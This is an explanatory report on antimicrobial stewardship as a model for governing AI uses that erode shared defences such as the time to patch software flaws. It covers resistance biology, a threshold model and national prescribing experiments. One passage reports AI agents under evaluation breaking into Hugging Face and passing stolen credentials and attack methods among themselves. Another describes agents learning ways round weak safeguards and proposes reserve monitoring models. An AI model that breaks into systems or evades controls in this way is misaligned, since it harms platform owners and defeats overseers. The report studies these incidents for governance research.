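# Antimicrobial stewardship as a model for limiting AI use that weakens shared defences

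## What antimicrobial stewardship is, and who has proposed it as a model for AI

Antimicrobial stewardship is the organised effort to use antibiotics and similar drugs only where they help, partly so that they keep working. Hospitals practise it through committees, pharmacists and rules about who may prescribe what, and governments support it with prescription laws and national counts of antimicrobial use. Since 2020 a handful of researchers have suggested that the people who govern AI could learn from it. The comparison is relevant to AI policy because antibiotics become less effective as people use them, and widespread use of capable AI may similarly weaken other protections everyone depends on, such as the time software makers have to fix a flaw before criminals exploit it.

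Antibiotics are drugs that kill bacteria or stop them from multiplying. Antimicrobials also include drugs against viruses, fungi and parasites. Resistance is a microbe's ability to survive a drug that used to kill it, and it spreads by natural selection. In a large population of bacteria, a few may carry a genetic change that protects them. The drug kills the rest, the survivors multiply, and the next course of the same drug meets more bacteria that it cannot kill. The advantage that a drug gives resistant microbes is called selection pressure. Gavi's *Common bacterial infections becoming increasingly untreatable, WHO warns* reports that by 2023 about one in six common bacterial infections were resistant to many of the drugs meant to cure them. It summarises a World Health Organization report on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections.

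As many as half of hospital patients receive antibiotics during their stay, and an estimated 30% of hospital use is unnecessary, according to *A machine learning model to predict optimal antibiotic use*. About one in five patients who receive antibiotics has an adverse effect, such as an allergic reaction or a gut infection with the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. An unnecessary course can therefore harm the patient as well as contribute to resistance.

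### What a stewardship team does

*What every intensivist must know about antimicrobial stewardship* (Paiva, Mergulhão and Salluh, 2020) traces the term to 1996, when the physicians John McGowan and Dale Gerding called for large trials to find which controls on drug use best prevent resistance. Paiva and colleagues rank keeping the drugs effective first among a programme's purposes and warn hospitals against running one mainly to save money. Amábile-Cuevas (2025), however, thinks safer care and lower costs are more attainable goals.

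Antimicrobial stewardship aims to reduce the misuse of antibiotics, not to end their use. Kates (2024), in *What Is Antimicrobial Stewardship?*, points out that calling a prescription misuse involves a moral judgement as well as one about bacteria. Getting the most benefit from antibiotics with the least resistance requires first agreeing how to weigh one against the other. Doctors can also differ on what counts as moderation. One may think it means giving tablets instead of a drip, while another may think it means choosing an intravenous drug that attacks few kinds of bacteria over a tablet that attacks many.

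*Every antibiotic, every day* (Campbell, Decloe and colleagues, 2017) describes the stewardship routine at Michael Garron Hospital, a 490-bed community teaching hospital in Toronto. At six o'clock every weekday morning, a computer listed all the patients on the participating wards who were receiving an antibiotic. Pharmacists with stewardship training compared each prescription with the local guidelines, if possible on the ward, where they could suggest changes directly to the treating team. They then reviewed their recommendations and the difficult cases with an infectious-diseases physician, and the stewardship team left a note in the patient's electronic record. If the matter was urgent, someone telephoned the responsible doctor or went in person, but the treating team always made the final decision.

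*Effectiveness and safety of a prospective audit and feedback-based antimicrobial stewardship program* describes a programme in which pharmacists checked dose, route and duration, and also recorded earlier laboratory findings, the antibiotics the patient had taken over the previous year, and any risk factors for particular resistant bacteria.

In Toronto the team made 4,499 recommendations on the three services, over periods of 30 to 51 months. A third concerned how long treatment should last, 22% advised stopping it, and 16% advised changing the route, typically from a drip to tablets. About 7% proposed a broader or different drug because the one in use might miss the likely cause of the infection. The team could not overrule doctors, but where it recorded the outcome, they accepted 93% of its advice on the surgical wards and more than 97% on the respiratory and medical wards.

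That routine is an example of audit and feedback, which means reviewing what prescribers did and telling them how it compares with a guideline or with their peers. Paiva and colleagues sort stewardship instruments into three classes and place audit and feedback in the enabling class, which other writers call persuasive. Enabling instruments make good prescribing easier or more likely while leaving the doctor free to choose. They also include education, written guidelines, and advice to move to a narrower drug once the laboratory has identified the microbe.

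Restrictive measures limit doctors' choices. A hospital may keep a restricted formulary, a list of drugs that doctors may prescribe only under set conditions or with a senior colleague's prior approval. It may also use automatic stop orders, which end a course on a fixed day unless a doctor renews it. Waiting for approval can delay treatment in intensive care, where a patient may need the right drug within the hour. Restriction can also strain relations between the stewardship team and the ward.

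Structural instruments change the surroundings in which doctors decide. They include faster diagnostic tests, computer prompts at the moment of prescribing, and surveillance, which is the routine measurement of drug use and resistance to inform decisions. Most of these work by enabling, as Paiva and colleagues note, so the two classes overlap. The more important distinction in practice is between instruments that need somebody with the power to refuse and those that need only somebody who can see what is going on.

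### When the comparison fits

A shared safety margin is a protection that many parties rely on and none owns. In medicine, working antibiotics are one example. Rogers Van Katwyk, Balasegaram and colleagues, in *A roadmap for sustainably governing the global antimicrobial commons*, call antimicrobial effectiveness a global common-pool resource, the economic term for a stock that many people can draw on and that each withdrawal reduces. Surgeons and cancer doctors rely on it as much as those who treat infections, since an operation or chemotherapy is far more dangerous if an infection that follows can't be cured.

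In software, the shared defence is the time between someone finding a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, and an attacker learning to exploit it. In that time, the program's maintainers have to carry out triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and what to fix first. They then write a patch that removes the flaw, and users have to install it. If all this happens in time, everyone is safe from that flaw. A hospital and a household may both depend on the same few weeks without knowing it. An AI model that finds flaws quickly can shorten this time by helping attackers, and it can also take up the maintainers' hours if thousands of people use it to send in reports.

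Policies designed for antibiotics will suit another shared defence only to the extent that use depletes that defence, the harm falls on others, somebody can observe the use, and somebody can refuse it.

Depletion comes first because a resource that use does not deplete does not need conserving. Withholding an antibiotic can keep it useful, but a hospital that bans a faulty heart monitor, though it may be right to do so, does not preserve good monitoring for later. Software is a mixed case, because the same search that reveals a flaw to an attacker can reveal it to the maintainer, who may then remove it permanently.

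Even careful, well-informed doctors with good intentions can make antibiotics less effective, because the harm falls on others. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (2026), antibiotics become less effective for the whole ward when each prescriber does what is best for the patient in front of them. Needless antibiotics also endanger the patient, so stewardship teams can often appeal to the patient's own interest. Someone who asks an AI model to search for flaws may face no such risk.

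The six o'clock list in Toronto made it possible to observe antibiotic use. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can keep comparable records of who asks for what, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run beyond its maker's control. A hospital can also refuse antibiotics, because they pass through a pharmacy and a doctor has to sign for them. An AI company can similarly refuse access under restricted release, when it makes a capable model available only to selected or verified users, but it loses this power once the files are public.

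### Three proposals to borrow the model

The first proposal came from medicine and concerned medical software. In a two-page opinion piece in JAMA, *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte (2020) urged health systems to set up "algorithmic stewardship" programmes. These would oversee AI tools much as antibiotic committees oversee drugs, and would ensure that staff used the tools safely, effectively and fairly, to the benefit of diverse groups of patients.

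Their concern was quality of care. An algorithm that underestimates how ill some patients are will harm those patients, but repeated use does not make it less effective at other hospitals. Of the four conditions, their proposal therefore relies on observation and the power to refuse, but does not require depletion. They adopted the committee from antibiotic stewardship, but their problem lacks the shared resource that makes an antibiotic committee's work particularly difficult.

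Three years later, Harlan Stewart of the research group AI Impacts asked how closely early warnings about antibiotic resistance resembled warnings about advanced AI, meaning systems that might surpass human intelligence. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, had warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little of the drug would breed resistant microbes. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) compares the two cases on five features.

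| Feature | Resistance in the 1940s | Risk from advanced AI, as Stewart saw it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fleming's warning came at least 20 years before the problem was urgent and widespread | Similar lead: public warnings since at least 2006 |
| Novelty | New: one person's use of a drug had rarely affected other people's health | Newer still: no superhuman intelligence exists to study in a laboratory |
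| Scientific concern | High: the experts whom the British government consulted in 1947 were unanimous | Lower: in a 2022 survey, 18% of machine-learning experts thought the problem of aligning AI with human aims unreal or unimportant |
| Complexity of prediction | Several smaller forecasts, each fairly easy for someone who followed the research | Also a chain of forecasts, but a harder one, resting on less established theory |
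| Feedback | Quick in the laboratory, slow for policy | Depends on how fast AI develops |

The two cases match best on timing, although resistance built up over decades and Stewart doubted that AI risk would be so gradual. Both also required people to act on forecasts about something unfamiliar. They differ on scientific concern and feedback, but the evidence for these differences is thinner than Stewart's conclusion suggests. Stewart found no survey from the 1940s to compare with the 2022 one, and 18% is a minority in any case. Stewart's discussion leaves the comparison of feedback open because it depends on the speed of AI development, yet Stewart concludes that the antibiotic effort had "much better feedback loops".

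Scientific agreement also had less effect than one might expect. In the 1940s, the bacteriologist Mary Barber ran what seem to have been the first hospital trials of restricted antibiotic use, but hardly anyone took notice. Britain controlled penicillin sales by law in 1947, but in 1953 it let farmers put antibiotics in animal feed. Stewart's study deals with warnings and how governments respond to them, and does not examine whether audit or restricted lists would work for AI.

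Sylvain Chassang of Princeton University came closer to the biology in *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), which studied whether populations of AI agents, programs that take actions and deal with one another, would keep serving people if their guiding principles could change over time. In the simulation, agents grew hops and barley, traded to make beer, and divided the beer between humans and investment in new farms. Generosity slowed growth, so selfish principles spread. Agents that refused to trade with selfish partners, but relaxed this rule when generosity in the population ran low, delivered 4,334 units of beer to humans, against about 3,400 to 3,500 under stricter rules. Even so, the share that went to humans declined over time.

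Chassang then drew three lessons from antibiotics, in a part of the paper that Chassang calls more speculative:

- Avoid weak exposure. Antibiotic concentrations too low to stop susceptible bacteria favour resistant ones. An agent that meets a feeble safeguard again and again, without anyone containing it, can likewise learn the way round, and the trick can then pass to other agents in files, prompts or code. A laboratory that runs agent experiments under poor security thus imposes a cost on everyone else.
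- Regulate stress tests. Researchers deliberately expose microbes to antibiotics to see how resistance might evolve, and biosafety committees oversee the riskier work. Chassang suggests that the riskiest AI experiments could need registration with an independent body, with stricter containment and logging as the capabilities at stake increase.
- Keep a reserve. The World Health Organization sets some antibiotics aside for cases where other treatments fail. The AI version would hold back some models for monitoring and intervention, so that the agents they may have to control have not already adapted to them.

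Support for these lessons comes from the bacterial research and one real incident, since the simulation did not test them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents passed discoveries, stolen credentials and attack methods to one another on an improvised message board, much as bacteria swap small rings of DNA that carry resistance genes. Chassang acknowledges that the reports do not suggest the agents made full copies of themselves. The incident is therefore good evidence that know-how spreads between agents, but weaker evidence for the selection of whole agents that the model assumes. Agents, unlike bacteria, can also plan ahead, which Chassang names as a limit of the comparison.

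The three proposals give AI different roles in the analogy. Eaneff and colleagues compare the algorithm to the drug, as something useful that professionals may misapply. Chassang compares the human safeguard to the drug and the AI agent to the bacterium. In the software example, using AI corresponds to using antibiotics, and it may deplete the time left for repair. A policy that works for one version of the analogy may not work for another. For example, limiting how often people consult a diagnostic algorithm would not conserve anything.

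As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built and tested an AI policy on the antibiotic model of conserving a shared margin. Hospitals have come closest, though their efforts concern quality. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have recommended multidisciplinary committees to govern AI, local testing before use and continuous monitoring afterwards. OR Manager (2025) reported that such guidance may be aspirational for many hospitals. Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) goes with a fill-in policy that sorts allowed and prohibited uses by risk.

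There is little data on how such arrangements perform. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), the governance of clinical AI in use has attracted much theory, including a review of 35 frameworks, but few working implementations. The paper describes one of the few, in which staff monitored an AI agent built into a hospital's electronic health records, had engineers correct the problems they found, and measured the effect of each correction in controlled experiments. This is a form of audit and feedback, applied to software instead of prescribers.

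## How antibiotic use uses up effectiveness, and whether using less restores it

The usual case for antimicrobial stewardship is that using a drug makes it less effective and using it less makes it effective again. The first claim can be true without the second. This matters for any attempt to copy stewardship for AI, because a policy that can slow a loss but not reverse it has to start early.

### How resistance builds up

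Resistance starts with a genetic change that the drug does not cause. A copying error in a bacterium's DNA may alter the part of the cell the drug attacks, or the bacterium may pick up a resistance gene from a neighbour. Resistant bacteria seem to have been rare in patients before doctors had antibiotics. As evidence, Amábile-Cuevas (2025), in *Antibiotic stewardship*, cites the Murray collection, whose bacteria came from patients of that period and lack resistance in laboratory tests.

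An antibiotic removes the competitors of resistant bacteria throughout the body, not only at the site of the infection. Eitan Yaffe and colleagues followed the gut bacteria of 60 volunteers who took ciprofloxacin, a quinolone antibiotic, for five days. *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026) reports that they detected 61 cases in which a mutation in one gene swept through a population of gut bacteria, and that most of these did not reverse at all. Resistance can be shorter-lived in other species. *Resistance decay in individuals after antibiotic exposure in primary care* (Bakhit, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 25 studies of patients outside hospital, most of them children. It found that resistance in *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia, rose fourfold soon after penicillin treatment and then declined.

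Bacteria spread on a ward by touch and through contaminated surroundings, the two routes that *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* simulates. A patient who has never taken the drug can therefore acquire resistant bacteria that someone else's treatment selected for.

Genes also pass between bacteria, sometimes of different species. Many resistance genes sit on plasmids, small rings of DNA that cells can pass to one another, or on transposons, stretches of DNA that can jump between a plasmid and the chromosome. In Finland, the share of urinary *Escherichia coli* resistant to trimethoprim, a drug for urinary infections, rose from about 10% to 40% between 1978 and 1984, while doctors were using the drug intensively. According to *Regional Dissemination of a Trimethoprim-Resistance Gene Cassette via a Successful Transposable Element*, resistance kept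 rising after the drug was withdrawn because the gene sat on a transposon that could insert stably into chromosomes as well as plasmids. Such transposons eventually spread around the world.

### Why resistance sometimes fades and sometimes stays

Resistance often makes bacteria grow more slowly when no drug is present. Pumping a drug out of the cell takes energy, and an altered protein may do its ordinary job less well. Biologists call this handicap the fitness cost of resistance. If doctors stop using the drug, susceptible bacteria can outgrow the resistant ones.

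The clearest demonstrations that using less of a drug can restore its effectiveness come from malaria, which is caused by a parasite. Malawi abandoned the drug chloroquine in 1993, after resistance had spread widely, and over the following decade the parasites became susceptible again. In Vietnam, more than 80% of parasites were resistant to another drug, piperaquine, when doctors replaced it as the first-line treatment in 2020. Resistance fell to nearly zero in a year and a half. Pennings suggests that piperaquine resistance harms the parasite more than chloroquine resistance does, which would explain the faster recovery.

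A fitness cost can disappear, however. A second, compensatory mutation may restore normal growth without removing the resistance, so that the resistant strain can compete with susceptible strains even where nobody uses the drug. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in patients. Laboratory studies have found compensation, but Chen and Fu (2018), in *Social learning of prescribing behavior can promote population optimum of antibiotic use*, cite clinical work in which it had little effect, and their model assumes a lasting cost.

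Co-selection can keep resistance common even when resistance still makes bacteria less fit. If one plasmid carries resistance genes against several drugs, treatment with any of them favours bacteria that resist them all. *Use of other antimicrobial drugs is associated with trimethoprim resistance* found that, among patients with urinary infections caused by *E. coli*, those who had received more than three prescriptions for penicillins such as amoxicillin were more likely to carry trimethoprim-resistant bacteria. This is consistent with co-selection but does not prove it, because people with many prescriptions may differ in other ways. After adjustment for other prescriptions, frequent use of nitrofurantoin, another drug for urinary infections, was associated with less trimethoprim resistance.

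Pennings concludes that when resistance falls consistently after a cut in use, several conditions probably hold. Resistance puts bacteria at a disadvantage when the antibiotic is absent, and compensatory mutations have not removed that disadvantage. The cut is real, with no informal or farm use continuing. Resistant strains are not arriving from neighbouring places faster than selection can remove them. Susceptible variants are still present, and the resistance gene is not linked to other genes that the bacteria need.

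### A threshold for overuse

A simple model shows how these forces combine. Let *a* be the fraction of infected or colonised people who are taking the drug. Let *s* be the weekly growth advantage that treatment gives a resistant strain over a susceptible one, and let *c* be the weekly cost of resistance. Resistant bacteria lose ground at rate *c* everywhere and gain ground at rate *s* in the treated fraction, so averaged over the population their growth exceeds that of susceptible bacteria by

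*s·a − c* per week.

When one population outgrows another at a steady rate, the ratio between them changes exponentially. Here that ratio is the odds of resistance, which is the resistant share divided by the susceptible share. Its natural logarithm, the log-odds, changes by *s·a − c* each week, so resistance spreads when *a* is greater than *c/s* and declines when *a* is smaller.

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 0.10 and *c* is 0.01. The threshold is then 10% of people treated. If 20% are treated, the log-odds of resistance rise by 0.01 a week, and the odds double in about 69 weeks. If treatment is cut to 5%, the log-odds fall by 0.005 a week, and the odds take about 139 weeks to halve. But if compensatory mutation lowers *c* to 0.002, the threshold drops to 2%, and resistance keeps growing even with only 5% of people treated.

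| Share of people treated | Odds of resistance when *c* = 0.01 | Odds of resistance when *c* = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Halve in 69 weeks | Halve in 347 weeks |
| 5% | Halve in 139 weeks | Double in 231 weeks |
| 10% | No change | Double in 87 weeks |
| 20% | Double in 69 weeks | Double in 39 weeks |

With the higher fitness cost, a drug that starts with 20% resistance reaches 33% after 69 weeks at the heavier use, and then takes twice as long at the lighter use to return to 20%. Even a complete ban cannot speed recovery beyond the rate *c*. Resistance can rise much faster than that. If everyone took the drug, the odds of resistance would double in less than eight weeks. Any shared safety margin with these properties can be lost much faster than it recovers.

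Co-selection adds another term to the weekly change. Suppose 10% of people take a second drug, and linked genes give the resistant strain an advantage of 0.05 a week in those people. This adds 0.005, exactly enough to cancel the recovery at 5% use. Resistance to the first drug would then stay the same, even though doctors had cut its use by three quarters.

Chen and Fu derived a similar threshold from a fuller model of infection, in which people catch susceptible or resistant strains, may or may not seek treatment, and recover at different rates. Their critical treated share is also a ratio, the resistant strain's handicap in spreading from person to person divided by its advantage in treated patients. Up to that share, more treatment lowers the total burden of disease because most infections are still curable. Beyond it, the resistant strain takes over and that burden jumps, so in this model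 society does best by treating right up to the threshold.

Actual thresholds are harder to state because *c* and *s* vary with the drug and the bacterium. *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)*, a review for hospital specialists, cites observations in Finland and Iceland suggesting that resistance appears once use exceeds 15 to 25 defined daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants a day (one dose is a standard day's treatment for an adult). It estimates that use must fall by at least half to reverse resistance. But Finland had a problem with macrolide resistance when use of those antibiotics was only 2.4 daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants a day.

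The formula also treats all use of a drug as equal. In the simulated ward, a software agent that had learned to prescribe chose the broad-spectrum drug in 57% of cases, compared with 34% under random prescribing. Yet the average resistant fraction at the end was lower under the agent, at 48% compared with 63%. The simulated drugs are hypothetical and random prescribing is an easy standard to beat, but the result suggests that the number of prescriptions alone may be a poor guide to selection pressure.

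### What happened when countries cut their use

The best-known success in reducing resistance by prescribing less came in Finland. In the early 1990s, resistance to erythromycin, a macrolide, was rising among group A streptococci, which cause many sore throats and skin infections. New national recommendations called on doctors to prescribe fewer macrolides to outpatients. *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics* (Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues, 1997) reports that consumption fell by 42%, from 2.40 daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants in 1991 to 1.38 in 1992, and stayed near the lower level. The resistant share of samples rose from 16.5% in 1992 to 19% in 1993, then fell to 8.6% in 1996.

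Finland had no comparison region, so resistance might have fallen even without the cut in antibiotic use. Evidence on the same bacterium from other countries is mixed. In one Italian district, resistance reached 50% in 1996 and then fell to 34% by the first half of 1998 as macrolide use declined, according to *Streptococcus pyogenes erythromycin resistance in Italy*. But *Decline in macrolide resistance rates among Streptococcus pyogenes causing pharyngitis in children* describes a later fall in Italy while national consumption was stable, and a Slovenian study that found more resistance after use had decreased. Resistant strains also become more or less common for reasons unrelated to antibiotic use, so the Finnish result is good evidence that resistance can be reversed but weaker evidence that the cut caused the whole fall.

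Britain made a far bigger cut, but resistance did not fall. After a national restriction, doctors there had almost stopped prescribing sulphonamides, an old class of antibacterial drugs, by the end of the 1990s. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK* (2001) compared *E. coli* from patients at the Royal London Hospital in 1991 and 1999, with more than 350 samples from each year. Over that period prescriptions fell by 97%, while resistance rose from 39.2% to 45.8%. The rise could be partly due to chance, but a substantial fall would have been visible in samples of that size. Lucinda Hall, one of the researchers, told Down To Earth in *UK's efforts to control antibiotic-resistant bacteria fails* that "a huge decrease in antibiotic prescriptions does not necessarily reduce resistance".

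Resistance was still high in 2004. In *Plasmids imparting sulfonamide resistance in Escherichia coli*, Bean, Livermore and Hall (2009) looked for the reason by examining the plasmids that carried *sul2*, the most common sulphonamide-resistance gene. Resistance may have persisted because *sul2* was linked to other resistance genes on those plasmids, because it did not reduce the bacteria's fitness, or because vets went on using the drugs. The threshold model can accommodate linkage and veterinary use, but no value of *c* alone could produce an increase in resistance when almost nobody takes the drug.

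The Swedish county of Kronoberg ran a more deliberate test. From October 2004 to September 2006, its doctors cut their use of trimethoprim and its combination with a sulphonamide by 85%. They prescribed more nitrofurantoin and pivmecillinam instead, and to some extent more ciprofloxacin. A neighbouring county without this change served as a control. The effect on resistance in *E. coli* was marginal. Pennings describes a slight decrease in Kronoberg and a slight increase in the control county, while *Utilizing collateral effects of antibiotic resistance to sustain antibiotic efficacy* describes a slight increase in Kronoberg. One Health Trust's (2010) summary of the experiment reports that trimethoprim resistance had no detectable fitness cost.

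Two years is long enough to test whether resistance falls only if its fitness cost, *c*, is substantial. With *c* at 0.01, a complete ban would have lowered the odds of resistance by about 65% in that time. With *c* at 0.002, it would have lowered them by about 19%, which ordinary variation could easily hide. The Kronoberg result therefore rules out quick recovery but does not show that resistance is permanent. England has since had a longer trial, after national advice in 2014 to use nitrofurantoin before trimethoprim for urinary infections. Trimethoprim use fell substantially between 2015 and 2023, but resistance declined very slowly.

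From April 2015, England's National Health Service also paid local health bodies, through its Quality Premium, for meeting targets to prescribe fewer antibiotics overall and fewer broad-spectrum ones. Researchers linked monthly prescribing in 6,882 general practices, from 2013 to 2018, to laboratory tests on 138,787 samples of *E. coli* from patients with bloodstream infections. For five broad-spectrum drugs, they compared what happened after the scheme began with a projection of the earlier trend.

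Prescribing of the five drugs fell by 13% immediately and kept falling. The researchers put it 57% below the projection by the end of 2018, but their own coefficients imply a gap of about 37%. They seem to have divided the gap by the actual rate instead of the projected one. Resistance to at least one of the drugs fell by about 5% immediately and ended 12% below its projection, calculated the same way as the 57%.

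Selection should change the slope of the resistance trend, so a sudden step is hard to attribute to it, even with the six-month delay that the researchers allowed for. In a second analysis, of individual practices, they found no immediate change in resistance and a continuing rise of about 0.2% a month. The adjusted version held prescribing constant, which could hide the effect they were looking for, but they found no immediate change in the unadjusted version either. They had no control group because the whole country joined the scheme at the same time. The English evidence fits a modest slowing of the rise in resistance better than a reversal.

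Results in Tayside, Scotland, were somewhat more encouraging. *Changes in resistance among coliform bacteraemia* followed patients from 2005 to 2015, before and after a 2009 programme in general practice, and found moderate reductions in resistance to three broad-spectrum classes among related gut bacteria. It also notes that, in earlier work, resistance has fallen more reliably among Gram-positive bacteria, such as streptococci, than among Gram-negative ones, such as *E. coli*. In Iceland, for example, penicillin resistance among pneumococci fell by 25% over five years, alongside a fall in penicillin use. The difference may be partly because Gram-negative gut bacteria often carry several resistance genes on one plasmid.

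Quinolone resistance in Gram-negative bacteria is an important exception. Israel restricted quinolones in 2001 to save them for possible anthrax attacks, and resistance in *E. coli* from urine fell from 12% to 9%. Reported cuts in use range from a quarter to a half, and neither the lower use nor the lower resistance lasted long. Pennings later compared quinolone use and resistance in *E. coli* across Europe between 2011 and 2021. Resistance rose in all three countries that increased prescriptions and fell in 15 of the 16 that reduced them. In the other, Sweden, use fell moderately and resistance rose somewhat.

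### Farms and hospitals

Some of the fastest falls in resistance have been on farms, perhaps because a government can stop a farm use almost completely. Denmark banned avoparcin, a feed additive, in 1995, when about 75% of *Enterococcus faecium* samples from chickens were resistant to it and related drugs. The share fell to 40% a year later and 20% the year after that, and eventually settled below 5%. China banned colistin as a feed additive for pigs in 2017. Resistance in *E. coli* from pigs fell from nearly 50% in 2015 to below 5% in 2018, though part of that decline came before the ban and remains unexplained.

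The threshold model puts such cases on one scale, by converting the shares to odds and assuming a steady rate of change.

| Case | Change in use | Resistant share | Implied change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoparcin, Danish chickens | Ban | 75% to 20% in two years | Halve in about 29 weeks |
| Macrolides, Finnish outpatients | 42% cut | 19% to 8.6% in three years | Halve in about 118 weeks |
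| Sulphonamides, London patients | 97% cut | 39.2% to 45.8% in eight years | Double in about 20 years |

The size of a cut in antibiotic use does not predict whether resistance will fall. Resistance fell in Finland after a 42% cut but not in London after a 97% cut, so the biology of each type of resistance must account for much of the difference.

There are more studies of hospitals, but their findings are less certain. *Effect of antibiotic stewardship on the incidence of infection and colonisation* (Baur, Gladstone and colleagues, 2017) combined 32 studies from 20 countries, covering about nine million patient-days. After stewardship programmes began, infection or colonisation with multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria was 51% less frequent. The reduction was 48% for Gram-negative bacteria with enzymes that destroy many penicillins and cephalosporins, and 37% for MRSA, a resistant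 form of *Staphylococcus aureus*. Audits were associated with a 34% reduction and restrictions on antibiotic use with a 23% reduction, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Programmes had no clear effect on quinolone-resistant Gram-negative bacteria or vancomycin-resistant enterococci.

These percentages are based on resistant cases per day of patient care, whereas the national studies report the share of bacteria that resist a drug. A hospital that improves hand hygiene will have fewer infections of every kind, including resistant ones, even if that share stays the same. Baur and colleagues found a 66% reduction where hospitals improved hand hygiene alongside stewardship, but only 17% where they did not. The 17% figure is the better guide to what prescribing changes can achieve alone.

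The result also depends on the type of study. More than half of the studies compared a period before the programme with a period after it, and these gave a 34% reduction. In such comparisons, any decline already under way would be counted as an effect of the programme. Interrupted time series, which use many measurements on each side of the change to allow for the earlier trend, gave a ratio of 1.20, meaning 20% more resistance, with a range of uncertainty from 3% less to 50% more. Only six studies contributed to that figure, and some may have been too short to detect a slow recovery. Still, the designs best able to separate the programme's effect from the earlier trend showed no benefit, which ought to lower confidence in the headline numbers.

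Studies of particular drugs are more favourable. In hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, quinolone prescriptions fell by more than 80% between 2007 and 2022, and resistance to quinolones fell in most of the bacteria that researchers tracked. A meta-analysis by Schuts and colleagues, which Pennings discusses, found that cutting the use of quinolones or the combination piperacillin-tazobactam could reduce resistance in hospital bacteria such as *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. It found no such evidence for carbapenems and third-generation cephalosporins. Pennings warns against reading much into this, because there were few studies and some of the hospitals in them had not managed to reduce use.

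Resistance can also be lowered without prescribing less, and sometimes prescribing less is the wrong approach. In New York City in the early 1990s, nearly 20% of tuberculosis cases were resistant to several drugs, in part because patients stopped their months-long treatment early. The city expanded a scheme in which health workers watched patients swallow their daily tablets, from fewer than 50 patients in 1983 to more than 1,200 in 1994. It also improved infection control in hospitals and in the city's jail. Tuberculosis declined, and resistant tuberculosis declined faster. Patients who completed more of their treatment took more of the drugs, which left fewer bacteria alive to become resistant.

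### Whether resistance should be the reason for stewardship

Amábile-Cuevas concludes from these disappointing results that stewardship is worth having, but that national programmes should stop promising to control resistance. Early studies found more resistance in countries with heavier antibiotic use, but later ones found that resistance was much more strongly linked to income, inequality, corruption, health spending and access to care. The argument relies heavily on two examples. Antibiotic use in Europe fell by half between 2008 and 2018, while resistance rose by 17%. Infections acquired in Mexico were more often resistant than similar ones acquired in the United States, although Americans consume nearly four times as many antibiotics.

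Amábile-Cuevas's explanation is that the link was once real but has weakened. Plasmids now carry more resistance genes and move more easily. About 70% of the world's antibiotics go to agriculture. Wastewater plants bring bacteria, antibiotics and other chemicals together, and some common chemicals may help genes move between cells. If resistance also puts bacteria at very little disadvantage, as Amábile-Cuevas thinks is usual, patients' prescriptions are a small part of the pressure towards resistance, and reducing them can achieve little.

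Even if it did not reduce resistance, stewardship would still prevent side effects and save money. American outpatients received 252 million antibiotic prescriptions in 2023, and Amábile-Cuevas cites an estimate that up to 76% of such prescriptions are probably inappropriate. Only three of the eight aims in the World Health Organization's 2019 guideline for poorer countries mention resistance. Amábile-Cuevas excludes hospital programmes from the main claim, accepting that they may reduce the resistance of particular bacteria to particular drugs.

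No direct reply to Amábile-Cuevas appears to have been published, but Pennings answered much of the argument in a review a year later, without mentioning Amábile-Cuevas. Amábile-Cuevas had called the idea that less use brings less resistance "mostly wrong", with few exceptions, and based this on papers from 1997 and 2000. The quinolone declines in Europe and in American veterans' hospitals came later and involve several species. They also match one drug with resistance to that drug, whereas a European total can rise because of one class while falling for another. However, Pennings chose to focus on successes, and notes that failed interventions may never be published. Her examples show that resistance can be reversed in many settings, but not how often cutting use will reverse it.

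Comparing Mexico with the United States does not show what would happen if doctors in either country prescribed less. Poor sanitation and crowding help bacteria spread, so a country may have a great deal of resistance at a modest level of use. The national experiments are better evidence, and their results differ roughly by drug and bacterium. Amábile-Cuevas's position is well supported for sulphonamides and trimethoprim in *E. coli*, but less so for quinolones.

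Amábile-Cuevas would put farm use of antibiotics at the top of any strategy because of its volume, but doubts that reducing it would control resistance, since studies of farm animals have not found a consistent link between use and resistance. The Danish and Chinese bans are hard to reconcile with that doubt, but they support making farm use a priority.

A larger difficulty is that restraint can work without making resistance fall. In the threshold model, cutting use from 20% to 5% of people lowers the weekly change in the log-odds of resistance by 0.015, whatever the fitness cost. If that cost is only 0.002, resistance grows at both levels of use, and a government that checked only whether resistance had fallen would judge the cut a failure. But a drug that starts with 1% resistance would reach 50% in about five years at 20% use and about 29 years at 5%.

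## Software repair: when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

Software repair is better documented than the other AI cases that resemble antibiotic resistance, because companies publish how many flaws their models find and how many of those flaws maintainers have fixed.

### From report to repair

Someone who finds a vulnerability normally tells the program's maintainers and few others, so that attackers do not learn of it before it is repaired. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes how the security team for PHP, the programming language behind most websites, triages reports. A person reads every report, tries to reproduce the fault and checks it against a written policy on what counts as a vulnerability. The team publishes each patch with an advisory and a CVE number, a public identifier for the flaw.

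The secrecy has a time limit. By convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch is ready sooner, about 45 days after the patch comes out, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains. Many maintainers are volunteers who can't always meet that schedule. *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), from the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers, suggests immediately sending a short reply that mentions the maintainer works on the project in their spare time. It also advises maintainers not to promise dates they may miss.

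The safety margin for a single flaw is a subtraction:

*margin = time until attackers can exploit the flaw − (wait in the queue + time to write the patch + time to install it)*

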